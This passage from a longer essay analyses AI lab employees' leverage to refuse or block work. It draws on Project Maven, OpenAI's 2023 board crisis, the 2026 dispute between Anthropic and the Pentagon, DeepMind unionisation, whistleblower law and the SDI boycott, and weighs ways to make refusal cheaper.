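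Two writers draw almost opposite lessons from the Manhattan Project about how much influence scientists have. Posner (2026), in *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?*, thinks that AI researchers are raising alarms just as the project's scientists did, and that those scientists felt powerless because they lacked the authority to impose limits. He begins with the letter in which Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to build the bomb before Germany could, much as AI labs now argue about their rivals. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) concludes that scientists have considerable influence and therefore a profound responsibility. The postwar record partly supports both views, since physicists helped win civilian control of nuclear research but failed to stop the hydrogen bomb.

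## Scarce skills as leverage: employee refusal from Project Maven onward

A researcher with scarce skills gives up more pay by refusing work, but her employer also loses more if she leaves. When many employees object to the same project, they can use that potential loss to bargain. Google's staff did this in 2018 and got the company to drop a Pentagon contract. They tried again in 2026, when their skills were far more valuable, and failed.

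### When a threat to leave works

Employee leverage is the power of staff to change an employer's decision because replacing them would be slow or costly. An employer that cares only about money gives in when

n × q × r > V

where the letters stand for the following:

- n: the number of employees who object
- q: the share of them the employer expects to leave if it goes ahead
- r: what it costs to lose each one, including the delay while a replacement learns the job
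- V: what the employer would lose by giving in

Staff therefore have the most leverage when they are slow to replace, many of them act together, each has another job to go to, and the firm values them more than the disputed work.

Suppose 1,000 employees object to a contract. The employer expects 5% of them, or 50 people, to leave and estimates that each departure would cost $2 million, for a total of $100 million. It would give up a contract worth $9 million but keep one worth $500 million. If the objectors had no good alternative jobs and the employer expected only four to leave, the expected cost would fall to $8 million and it would keep even the smaller contract.

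Researchers can also raise r by acting together. If a whole team leaves, nobody who knows how its systems work remains to train replacements, as colleagues could if only one researcher left.

Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, said in 2019 that AI researchers should vote with their feet, because their scarcity gave each of them a lot of power. Belfield (2020) opens *Activism by the AI Community* with this remark and largely agrees with it. He argues that AI companies depend on people who are hard to replace, and that a company like Google, which sells to the public, is more exposed to bad publicity than one like Palantir, which sells to a few large clients. But few staff belonged to unions and many had signed non-disclosure agreements, which put them at a disadvantage. Belfield also cites a small British survey in which 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought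 might harm society, compared with 5% of all tech workers.

### Project Maven

In April 2017 the US Department of Defense set up a team to speed up the military's use of machine learning. Its work became known as Project Maven, and Google signed a $9 million contract to build software that could recognise objects in drone footage. *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) reports that many people saw the contract as a trial run for JEDI, a $10 billion deal to provide the Pentagon's cloud computing.

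Google's Maven contract became public in March 2018. In April, employees sent an open letter to its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saying the company should not be in the business of war. They asked him to cancel the contract and promise that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. They also warned that Maven would damage Google's "ability to compete for talent" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*, 2018).

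The signers anticipated the objection that another company would do the work if Google didn't. In a passage that Common Dreams (2018) quotes, they replied that Microsoft's and Amazon's involvement made the contract no less risky for Google, because of its motto, "Don't Be Evil", and its reach into billions of people's lives. Their argument concerned Google's reputation, so it applied even if the project continued without Google.

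About 3,000 people signed the petition early on, and the total reached about 4,000, roughly 5% of Google's staff at the time. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) reports that about a dozen resigned. Gizmodo (2018) called these the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision, and quoted one departing employee as increasingly unimpressed by how the company treated people's concerns. Executives had debated some of the petition's authors in front of staff in April, but this did little to calm employees.

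Nine influential Google engineers refused to build an "air gap", a physical separation between the machines holding government data and all the company's others. Google needed the air gap to compete for secret government work, and without it would have been at a serious disadvantage against Amazon and Microsoft. Boag and colleagues cite reporting that the job was not very difficult and that Google could easily have found others to do it. But managers didn't want to alienate or bypass these engineers.

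In June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract, which ran until the following March. A week later it published a set of AI principles, including a promise not to build weapons, or surveillance technology that violated internationally accepted norms. This was less than the signers had asked for, since Pichai said Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training. In October Google also withdrew from the bidding for JEDI. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also said it lacked some of the necessary government certifications, so it may not have given up much by withdrawing.

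The dozen or so who resigned were only about one in 7,000 employees. Google presumably feared that more people would leave or that good candidates would stop applying. It also had little revenue to lose by giving in. Its parent company, Alphabet, took in about $137 billion in 2018, so the $9 million from Maven was about 35 minutes' revenue. Emails published by The Intercept showed that Google's managers hoped the work would grow to $250 million a year, but even that would have been less than 0.2% of Alphabet's revenue.

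Amazon and Microsoft took over the analysis of drone footage, according to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026). Palantir later became the main contractor for Maven's software, and by 2025 the Pentagon had raised the limit on that contract to about $1.3 billion, more than 140 times the value of Google's. The protesters had succeeded in keeping Google out of the project, but the project still grew much larger.

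### How companies learned to wait

Other campaigns from the same period had mixed results. The table draws on Belfield and on Boag and colleagues.

| Campaign | Who took part | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge not to build a registry of Muslims, 2016 | 2,843 tech workers at many companies | About ten large companies made similar promises, and the Trump administration did not build one |
| Boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, over suspected weapons research, 2018 | 50 AI researchers | KAIST soon said it would not work on autonomous weapons |
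| Walkout over Google's handling of sexual harassment, 2018 | 20,000 employees and contractors | Google stopped forcing full-time staff to settle such disputes in private arbitration |
| Letter against selling facial recognition to police, 2018 | 500 Amazon employees, alongside researchers and civil rights groups | Amazon suspended sales in June 2020, during mass protests against police violence |
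| Letters against GitHub's contract with US immigration enforcement, 2019 | Hundreds of employees and over 700 outside developers | GitHub kept the contract |

The KAIST boycott required very little sacrifice from the 50 researchers who took part. None had to leave a job, because they withheld only future collaboration, and a university that wants to work with leading researchers can hardly ignore that. Most lab employees do not have this option and have to strike, risk dismissal or resign to withhold their work.

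Boag and colleagues classified 150 ethical protests by tech workers up to 2021, using an archive built mainly from English-language news. Of these, 73 were letters or petitions and only 11 were protest strikes. None was a strike by a majority of a company's staff. In 2017 and 2018, a vocal 1–3% of workers could sometimes win by creating bad publicity, but companies later became more willing to wait it out. The archive often omits how many people took part, so it can't show precisely how support affected results. Still, the change makes sense, because a letter works as a threat only while managers believe that some of the signers will do more than sign.

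Companies can also hold out longer when software engineers stop work than when many other workers do. Deliveries stop when drivers do, but a website can run for months without new features. Pre-training specialists may be an exception while a large model is training, because an unfixed fault can leave thousands of expensive chips idle. Their position may be similar to one that Boag and colleagues recall from a pork factory, where the few workers who unloaded hogs could halt the whole production line.

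Two months after Google gave up Maven, its staff learned that it was planning a censored search engine for China, and they had to campaign again. Two of the people who circulated a letter against the plan complained of "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". But optimism about tech workers' power lasted for some years, and MIT Technology Review's *Why the balance of power in tech is shifting toward workers* (2022) reported that a record number of tech workers' unions had formed in the US the year before.

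### OpenAI's staff, November 2023

The most successful threat by AI employees to leave their jobs was meant to reinstate a chief executive, not to refuse dangerous work. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Three days later, employees wrote that they might leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 signed, including Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had voted for the dismissal. Altman was back within five days, and most of the board left.

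All four conditions held. OpenAI could not have replaced the more than nine-tenths of its staff who threatened to leave. Microsoft had offered them all jobs at the same pay. They would have kept their colleagues and, because OpenAI already trained its models on Microsoft's computers, their access to compute. A researcher who leaves alone usually loses both. A mass departure would have left the board in charge of an almost empty company.

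Equity gave the staff a strong reason to act together. Investors were preparing a tender offer that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and a collapse could have made the employees' shares nearly worthless just before they could sell. Many may also have admired Altman or thought the board had explained its decision badly. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed him, said the following year that staff had heard the company would be destroyed unless he returned, and that some feared retaliation if they opposed him. Because of these pressures, the signatures are poor evidence of what individual employees wanted.

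The same equity would discourage a moral refusal. In 2023 it rewarded employees for supporting the company's growth against a non-profit board that was supposed to put safety ahead of profit. If they had threatened to leave unless OpenAI stopped training a dangerous model, success would have reduced the value of their shares. Still, the episode shows that nearly everyone at a frontier lab can, within a few days, commit to leaving if they have somewhere to go together.

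### Google stops giving way

In April 2024, Google employees occupied company offices in New York and California to protest against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government. Police arrested nine of them. Google dismissed 28 people within days and about 20 more the following week, saying they had disrupted its offices. The organisers said some of those dismissed had only watched the protest.

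Google said the contract was not for highly sensitive or classified military work. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) describes it as supplying AI tools to Israel's military and leading weapons manufacturers.

The protest met few of the conditions for leverage. The 50 or so protesters were a tiny fraction of Google's roughly 180,000 employees, and many did work that other engineers could take over. Google had cut 12,000 jobs the year before, so good alternative jobs were harder to find. The contract was more than a hundred times the size of Google's original Maven deal, though Google shared it with Amazon. By dismissing the protesters, Google made later protests financially riskier for anyone with unvested shares.

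Researchers with scarcer skills did no better when they protested by letter. In May 2024, nearly 200 DeepMind staff, about 5% of the lab, signed a letter asking it to end its military contracts. The share was about the same as in the Maven protest, but this time Google kept the contracts.

In February 2025 Google removed the promise about weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. Hassabis, who had once told researchers how much power they had, co-wrote the announcement, which argued that democracies should lead in AI. Employees did not protest on the scale they had in 2018. Google had made the promise less than seven years earlier, when its staff had more leverage, and nothing bound the company to keep it.

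In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), Laura Nolan, an engineer who had resigned over Maven, explained what had changed since. She blamed layoffs and cost-cutting across the industry, but also said that Google had learned from Maven. It had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for employees to find out who agreed with them. This reduced the number of employees who could act together, without changing anyone's opinion.

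### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. When the talks failed, the government cancelled its contracts with the company and labelled it a supply-chain risk, a label it had previously given only to foreign companies.

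Employees of Anthropic's competitors sided with Anthropic. More than 100 Google AI staff asked Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, to adopt the same limits, according to The Decoder. Others signed an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided", urging the leaders of Google and OpenAI to keep refusing both uses. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* counted over 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google. The total later reached nearly a thousand, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*.

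The letter's signers were trying to solve the problem that Maven had exposed. A company that refuses military work may lose it to a competitor, so each has a reason to accept first. In a passage quoted by Reece (2026), the signers accused the government of dividing the companies through fear "that the other will give in", and argued that this could work only while nobody knew where the others stood. If every lab had refused, none would have lost business to another, and V would have been smaller for all of them.

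OpenAI signed its own agreement within hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed. One senior employee, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned over it. More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Dean, then filed a court brief supporting Anthropic's challenge to the government. They argued that punishing Anthropic would damage American competitiveness. They signed as individuals, which let them help a rival without asking their employers to give up anything.

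In the clearest concession of the dispute, Altman apologised for what he called a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, told Fortune that OpenAI's contract seemed to include some guarantee against certain kinds of domestic surveillance, though the company had published only part of the contract. Customers were boycotting ChatGPT at the same time, so it is impossible to say how much of the change was due to staff.

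Google's employees won less from their protest. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reported that in late April, as the company neared its own deal, AI researchers there asked Pichai to refuse all classified military work. They pointed out that they couldn't know how the military used their models on secret networks. ICT Business' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use* reported more than 560 signatures, over 20 of them from directors, vice presidents and senior DeepMind researchers. The total eventually reached about 1,000.

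Google signed anyway, and told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military. Its contract includes language against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without human oversight, but experts told Fortune that nothing obliges the Pentagon to follow that language. Bullock reads the contract as also requiring Google to remove safeguards that stop the government from doing something lawful. Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, publicly called it shameful.

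A thousand people were about 0.5% of Google's staff, compared with 5% over Maven, though they were a larger share of its AI researchers. An anonymous DeepMind researcher told Fortune that many colleagues had never heard of the deal, because management hadn't announced it.

Google also had much more to lose by giving in to employees. In 2018 it risked losing a small contract and perhaps some later ones. In 2026 the government had just told every defence contractor to stop using Anthropic's products. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had accepted similar terms, so refusing would have left Google exposed without keeping AI out of classified systems.

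The employees' brief has not ended Anthropic's difficulties either. A federal court in California ruled in August that one version of the designation was unconstitutional retaliation, but in September an appeals court upheld another version by two votes to one. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to "Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld", by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Both rulings were based on the law and on Anthropic's own arguments, so there is little reason to think the brief decided either of them.

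### A union at DeepMind

Some DeepMind employees in Britain concluded that letters were not enough, and in May 2026 they asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. According to Fortune (2026), the CWU said 98% of its members at DeepMind had backed the move, but staff as a whole had not voted, so the figure is weak evidence of support among all staff.

Morningstar's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* reports that the staff wanted Google to restore its promise on weapons and surveillance, set up an independent ethics body and give each employee the right to refuse projects on moral grounds. JBizNews' *Google DeepMind UK Staff Move to Unionize* adds that organisers discussed "research strikes", in which staff would temporarily stop work on products such as Gemini. Unlike a letter or a resignation, a strike would let employees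 withhold their work while keeping their jobs.

Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through a public mediator, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The talks went badly, and on 12 November the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that handles such disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. In Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), a CWU officer complains that management treated the talks as box-ticking, and Google replies that it acted in good faith and listened to both supporters and opponents of a union. The ballot would cover about 1,000 people, though *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) puts the number at 1,200.

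Even if the unions win recognition, Google may not have to discuss military work. It argues that staff can negotiate only over matters such as pay, hours and holiday, and British law limits compulsory bargaining to those three. The unions would need leverage to get the company to discuss anything else.

Steinhorn, who is sympathetic to the campaign, thinks the staff have that leverage. She reports that DeepMind's managers worry about people leaving and haven't laid anyone off for years. Researchers who object to military work also have an unusually good alternative in Anthropic, which pays at least as well and refused the Pentagon's terms. Many who leave DeepMind already go there, though nobody knows how many leave because of military contracts.

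DeepMind's staff have already won a smaller concession. Their contracts barred them for life from criticising the company, and *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports growing frustration with the restriction. After the engineer Sofia Liguori resigned and published her contract, the company began looking at changing the clause retroactively, according to Steinhorn. The union organiser Jane McAlevey, quoted by Boag and colleagues, holds that "High concession costs require high power", and changing a clause is a far smaller concession for Google than leaving a Pentagon contract.

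A change in the law is also helping unions to recruit. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google agreed in November to let another union, Prospect, into its British offices after unions gained a right to enter workplaces. American researchers have less of a union tradition to build on. Steinhorn cites official figures showing that 3.7% of US workers in computing and mathematical jobs belong to unions, compared with about 10% in other occupations. A DeepMind employee told her that some Anthropic staff were also interested in organising, but this account is second-hand and doesn't indicate how many.

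### When the disputed work is the whole business

Maven was a side project for Google, but superintelligence is the main goal of several frontier labs. A lab that stopped pursuing it at its staff's request would give up much of what investors paid for. If 500 of Anthropic's researchers threatened to leave and each departure would cost the company $100 million, the total would be $50 billion, about 3% of the company's value at its listing. Management would be very unlikely to abandon frontier development to avoid that loss.

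Researchers could still slow the work without persuading management if enough of them left that the lab couldn't keep up its old pace. OpenAI's staff were ready to leave in such numbers in 2023, but they expected to carry on at Microsoft with the same colleagues and similar pay. People who refused frontier work altogether would have no such employer ready to hire them all.

Employees are more likely to win smaller demands. They might get a lab to delay a release by a month or let outside evaluators test a model, since neither would threaten the business. Safety teams would have particular leverage at a lab that could not release a model without their work.

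### Whether AI agents will weaken the threat

Belfield expected employees' leverage to depend on whether the supply of AI researchers caught up with demand. He was thinking of supply from new graduates, but AI agents can now do part of the work. OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in March 2026 and 46% in October.

These figures don't mean agents can do almost half of a researcher's job. A research project takes months, and someone has to choose the question, break it into tasks and notice when a result is wrong. Researchers also presumably hand over the tasks they think agents can manage. But the success rate doubled in seven months, and OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

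Partial automation may weaken employees' leverage less than it seems to. Suppose a lab has 100 researchers who spend half their time on work that agents can take over. If 30 resign, the remaining 70 can spend all their time on the other half, and the lab does 1.4 times as much research as before. But a rival that keeps its 100 researchers and uses the same agents does twice as much as before, so the lab is 30% behind, just as it would have been without agents. In a close race, r stays high until agents can do the rest of the job too. After that, a lab with enough chips could replace a researcher almost at once.

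The market for top researchers shows no sign of that yet. Labs were still competing for people such as Noam Shazeer and John Jumper in June 2026, and an employer would be unlikely to pay so much for researchers it thought agents could soon replace. But it might want them because the next two or three years will determine who builds the automated researcher. In that case, their leverage could peak shortly before it disappears.

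Less sought-after staff already feel insecure about their jobs. TechSpot's *Over 4,500 Google workers demand layoff protections* describes a July 2026 petition with more than four times as many signatures as the letter against the Pentagon deal. Workers who fear being laid off can't credibly threaten to quit. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Fortune thought that shrinking headcounts had made it harder to organize the kind of opposition that ended Google's part in Maven.

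Automation could also concentrate leverage among fewer employees. If a lab came to depend on 50 people, they could reach an agreement more easily than 4,000 could. But the lab could offer each of them an extra $10 million to stay, at a total cost of $500 million, and those who took it would have more to lose by objecting later. Organisers at DeepMind told Steinhorn that they want a union now, before companies can claim that researchers too are replaceable.

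## Measures that would make refusal cheaper

Lab staff who can't get a project cancelled can still refuse to work on it, and donors, governments and employers could all reduce what staff lose by refusing. A graduate who chooses a university over a lab gives up about $716,000 in pay over four years, as well as equity and access to compute. The lost pay is the easiest of these to offset.

### Paying people to work elsewhere

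A donor can close the pay gap for a few years by funding a fellowship that tops up a university salary, or permanently by endowing a chair, a professorship funded by investment income. The table assumes that universities pay fellows the usual $171,000 and that endowments pay out 4% a year.

| What the donor matches | Annual pay | Cost of a four-year fellowship | Cost of an endowed chair |
|---|---|---|---|
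| An assistant professor's pay | $171,000 | Nothing | $4.3 million |
| The graduate's lab salary | $350,000 | $716,000 | $8.8 million |
| Her lab salary and equity | $850,000 | $2.7 million | $21 million |
| A recent hire's salary and $8.1 million of unvested equity | About $2.6 million | $9.8 million | $66 million |

Philanthropists could afford to match salaries. A hundred four-year fellowships for new graduates would cost about $72 million. One percent of the $14 billion that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have cashed out would pay for nearly 200 of them.

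Each additional refusal costs more than each fellowship, because a fund can't tell who would have refused a lab job anyway. If eight of ten fellows would have turned the labs down without the money, each of the two additional refusals costs $3.6 million. The fund could require applicants to show a lab offer, but then more people would apply to labs, and some would accept the jobs.

Donors may also have conflicts of interest. Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel's 1974 book *Advice and Dissent* points out that scientists who challenge government or industry usually depend on one or the other for money. Lab employees who paid for fellowships would have a similar conflict, because refusals that hurt the company would reduce the value of their shares.

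A fellowship doesn't supply colleagues or chips, so some researchers would prefer an institute. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body funded by British taxpayers that tests frontier models, advertised technical posts in 2025 at about £65,000 to £145,000. The top of that range, roughly $190,000, is only a little more than the graduate would earn at a university. The institute mainly reduces K, the value of the research she loses, because its staff can test some models before release.

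LawZero, Bengio's non-profit, offers research that differs from the labs' own. Fortune (2026) describes its plan for a model with no agenda, which would only make honest predictions about the world and could help oversee more powerful AI agents. Someone who knows how to train large models could probably use much of that knowledge there. But 80,000 Hours' *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* mentions critics who think the project may come too late, because frontier models are advancing so fast and cost so much to match. Public computing programmes can reduce K too, though none gives one researcher a frontier-scale cluster.

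An early employee with $20 million in vested shares needs a worthwhile job more than pay. Ignoring tax, she could endow her own professorship for $4.3 million and have more than $15 million left.

Researchers on visas need a sponsor as well as a salary. People on an H-1B, the main US visa for skilled workers, normally have 60 days after a job ends to find another. Extending that period would cost the government very little and would reduce P, the legal or political penalty for leaving.

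### Keeping equity and the right to speak

A charity is unlikely to replace millions of dollars in lost equity, but a lab can let people who leave keep more of what has vested by giving them longer to exercise their options. The usual limit is 90 days after leaving, partly because US tax law treats many options less favourably after three months. Some companies, including Pinterest, have given long-serving staff years instead.

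At Anthropic's offer price, 100,000 shares bought with options at $2.91 each would be worth about $8 million more than they cost. A longer exercise period would preserve that gain for someone who couldn't otherwise raise the money in time. It would also dilute other shareholders' holdings, because options that would have lapsed could be exercised. A recent hire would gain much less, since most of her equity hasn't vested.

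Laws can also stop companies from making staff give up their right to report dangers. OpenAI's exit agreements raised this concern in 2024. Senator Chuck Grassley's office argues that severance and nondisclosure agreements at some AI companies discourage staff from going to the government. His bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would protect employees, contractors and former staff who report dangers to regulators, Congress or their own managers, and would prevent contracts from waiving these rights.

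Under the US Senate bill, a worker who suffered retaliation could get back her job and seniority and receive twice her lost pay, as well as compensation for other losses. A researcher on $600,000 who spent a year out of work would receive $1.2 million plus interest. The bill doesn't say whether lost pay includes shares that would have vested. In June 2026, LegisLetter's *S. 1792* listed no action on the bill since it went to committee in May 2025. The bill will lapse in January 2027 if Congress doesn't pass it first.

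California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The text on FindLaw protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds several gaps:

- Only staff responsible for dealing with critical safety incidents clearly have protection for reporting a catastrophic danger that breaks no law.
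- The danger must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- Contractors have no protection.
- The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation.

The fine is tiny compared with the $8.1 million that a recent hire could forfeit, so deterrence has to come mostly from the threat of a lawsuit. The law is more helpful there, because once an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the lab must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

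Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill covers a warning addressed to the public, such as Coxon's.

### Protection for refusing the work itself

Whistleblower laws protect people who pass on information, which is different from protecting people who refuse to do the work. If an engineer thinks a planned training run is dangerous, SB 53 may let her report it to the attorney general without losing her job. But the lab can still tell her to start the run and dismiss her if she refuses.

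Advocate's *Protecting whistleblowers* explains that California law protects employees who report illegal activity and, separately, those who refuse to take part in it. Workers there can also refuse certain tasks that break workplace safety standards, according to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025). These rules don't help someone who objects to building a powerful model, because building one is legal.

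California's SB 53 may have widened the right to refuse. It requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. An employee could therefore probably refuse to help release a model if the release would breach the framework, or to write a misleading safety report. If a future law banned some kinds of training, Californian staff would gain a right to refuse to do that work too.

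Medicine has a broader right of conscience. Under the Church Amendments, which the US Congress passed in the 1970s, people may refuse to assist with research funded through federal health programmes if it conflicts with their religious beliefs or moral convictions. AI has no equivalent. US employers must try to accommodate sincere religious beliefs, and some moral beliefs that people hold as strongly, unless doing so would substantially burden the business.

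Germany's constitution guarantees freedom of conscience, though Witschen observes in *Restriktive Auslegungen des Rechts auf Gewissensfreiheit* that courts have rarely applied it outside military service cases. The Federal Labour Court applied it to employment on 24 May 1989 (Kort 1990, *Anmerkung zum Urteil des BAG vom 24.05.1989*). A doctor at a drug company had refused to help develop an anti-nausea drug because armies might use it to keep soldiers with radiation sickness fighting. The court held that employers must take a serious conflict of conscience into account when they assign work. An employer may still dismiss the objector if it has no other work for him.

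That exception would matter a great deal at a frontier lab. Managers could move an engineer from a weapons contract to a chatbot, but they would struggle to find other work for a pre-training specialist who objected to pre-training.

No frontier lab seems to offer its researchers a contractual right to refuse. DeepMind's British staff want one in a union agreement, and Steinhorn reports that it would let them withdraw their work from technology that governments might use for indiscriminate killing or surveillance. An employee who declined such a project would then lose almost nothing, and Google would bear the cost of reassigning her.

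### Refusing together

People who refuse alone may also miss support from others who have made the same choice. The Society for Social Responsibility in Science, founded in 1949 by the Viennese engineer Victor Paschkis, offered some of that support. According to SNAC's *Society for Social Responsibility in Science*, it emphasised constructive alternatives to militarism and may have ended after Paschkis resigned in 1974. It had only hundreds of members, so it can't have helped many find non-military work, though the exact number is unclear. 80,000 Hours now runs an online job board that has advertised posts at LawZero, but a job board doesn't fund the posts it lists.

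Scientists refused on a much larger scale in 1985 and 1986. President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars", was meant to produce a shield against nuclear missiles. Physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois circulated a pledge "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", as reproduced by the American Physical Society (APS). By 13 May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. Steve Nadis, writing in Science for the People in 1988, put the total at more than 7,000 in the United States and 12,000 worldwide. The American signers included 57% of the faculty at the 20 highest-rated physics departments.

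Many who signed the pledge gave up very little. APS's *Interface with the Public* raises the question of whether it is misleading for a student to renounce money she never intended to seek. Scientists at government and industrial laboratories had more to lose because they had little control over where their funding came from. For some of them, signing would have amounted to a promise to resign, so the laboratory scientists sent Congress a letter of concern instead. AI lab employees are in much the same position as these scientists.

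Some academics did take risks. Donald Hicks, a senior Pentagon official, told the Senate in 1985 that he wasn't interested in funding outspoken critics of the department's aims, even for basic research. Harrison Barrett, a physicist at the University of Arizona, gave up 20 years of work on optical computing to concentrate on medical imaging because the military had become so involved in optical computing. After 27 years in defence research, Richard Ruquist left a lucrative job at a contractor in 1987 and became a visiting scientist at MIT.

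The pledge didn't stop the research. James Ionson, who ran the SDI programme's university research, remarked that "two second-rate scientists are as good as one first-rate one." According to Physics Today, a department head at Cornell estimated in late 1985 that a fifth to a quarter of the electrical engineering faculty had shown interest in SDI contracts.

But John Kogut, one of the organisers, wanted to slow the programme's growth to give Congress time to reconsider, as he told The Christian Science Monitor in *Scientists lining up for and against Reagan's 'star wars'*. Congress later tried to cut $2 billion from the $5.7 billion Reagan wanted for 1988. A congressional aide told Nadis that he couldn't say how much of the change was due to the boycott, since many scientific groups were criticising the programme. SDI's director said in 1986 that the signature campaign was having "a lot of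 impact", though a spokesman claimed a year later that it had had none. The pledge probably had more effect by making opposition visible than by depriving SDI of staff.

It may also have increased the stigma of SDI work. James Melcher, who distributed the pledge in MIT's engineering departments and so was hardly neutral, said that people there avoided the subject as if it were something disgusting. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Jack Ruina shared the concern about the programme's goals but urged extreme caution about pressuring colleagues. In the organisers' defence, the pledge bound only those who signed it, and activists at Cornell had dropped the idea of banning SDI research from campus.

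A pledge to resign would be less risky for lab researchers if it took effect only once enough of them had signed. If 200 pre-training specialists promised to leave once all 200 had signed, nobody would have to quit alone, though each would still lose their unvested equity.

### Whether subsidised refusal would slow the work

If a lab can quickly fill the post that a researcher turns down, a fellowship may change only who does the work. Ionson evidently thought so. But a less able replacement who missed a 2% saving on a $1 billion annual compute budget would cost the lab more than 100 times the graduate's yearly fellowship. Few graduates would find such a saving, so a fund would do best to choose people whom labs would struggle to replace.

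David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned from a $1,000-a-day SDI advisory panel, accepted that his decision would not stop the programme. He argued that there would be no programme if everyone who knew it couldn't work refused to take part. By his reasoning, subsidising refusal would help stop a programme only if the subsidy reached enough people.

Subsidies could draw the most cautious people out of the labs, as could Bengio's call to leave. Donors could reduce this risk by funding people who make models more powerful ahead of safety staff. A contractual right to refuse particular projects would also help, because cautious employees could use it without leaving. Employees who moved to an outside evaluator could still find problems in the labs' models if the labs gave them access.

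No charity can match the largest packages. An endowed chair that paid as much as Matt Deitke's $250 million over four years would take about $1.6 billion. But a subsidy doesn't have to cover everything a researcher gives up, because her own objection and the stigma she avoids also count in favor of refusing. For the graduate, a fellowship that matched the lab's salary would reduce the cost of refusal from 19.4 years of academic salary to 15.2. For the recent hire, matching her salary would cost $1.7 million, more than twice as much, and would reduce the cost of refusal only from 60.9 years to 50.9. A donor's money therefore goes further when it reaches researchers before they join a lab.
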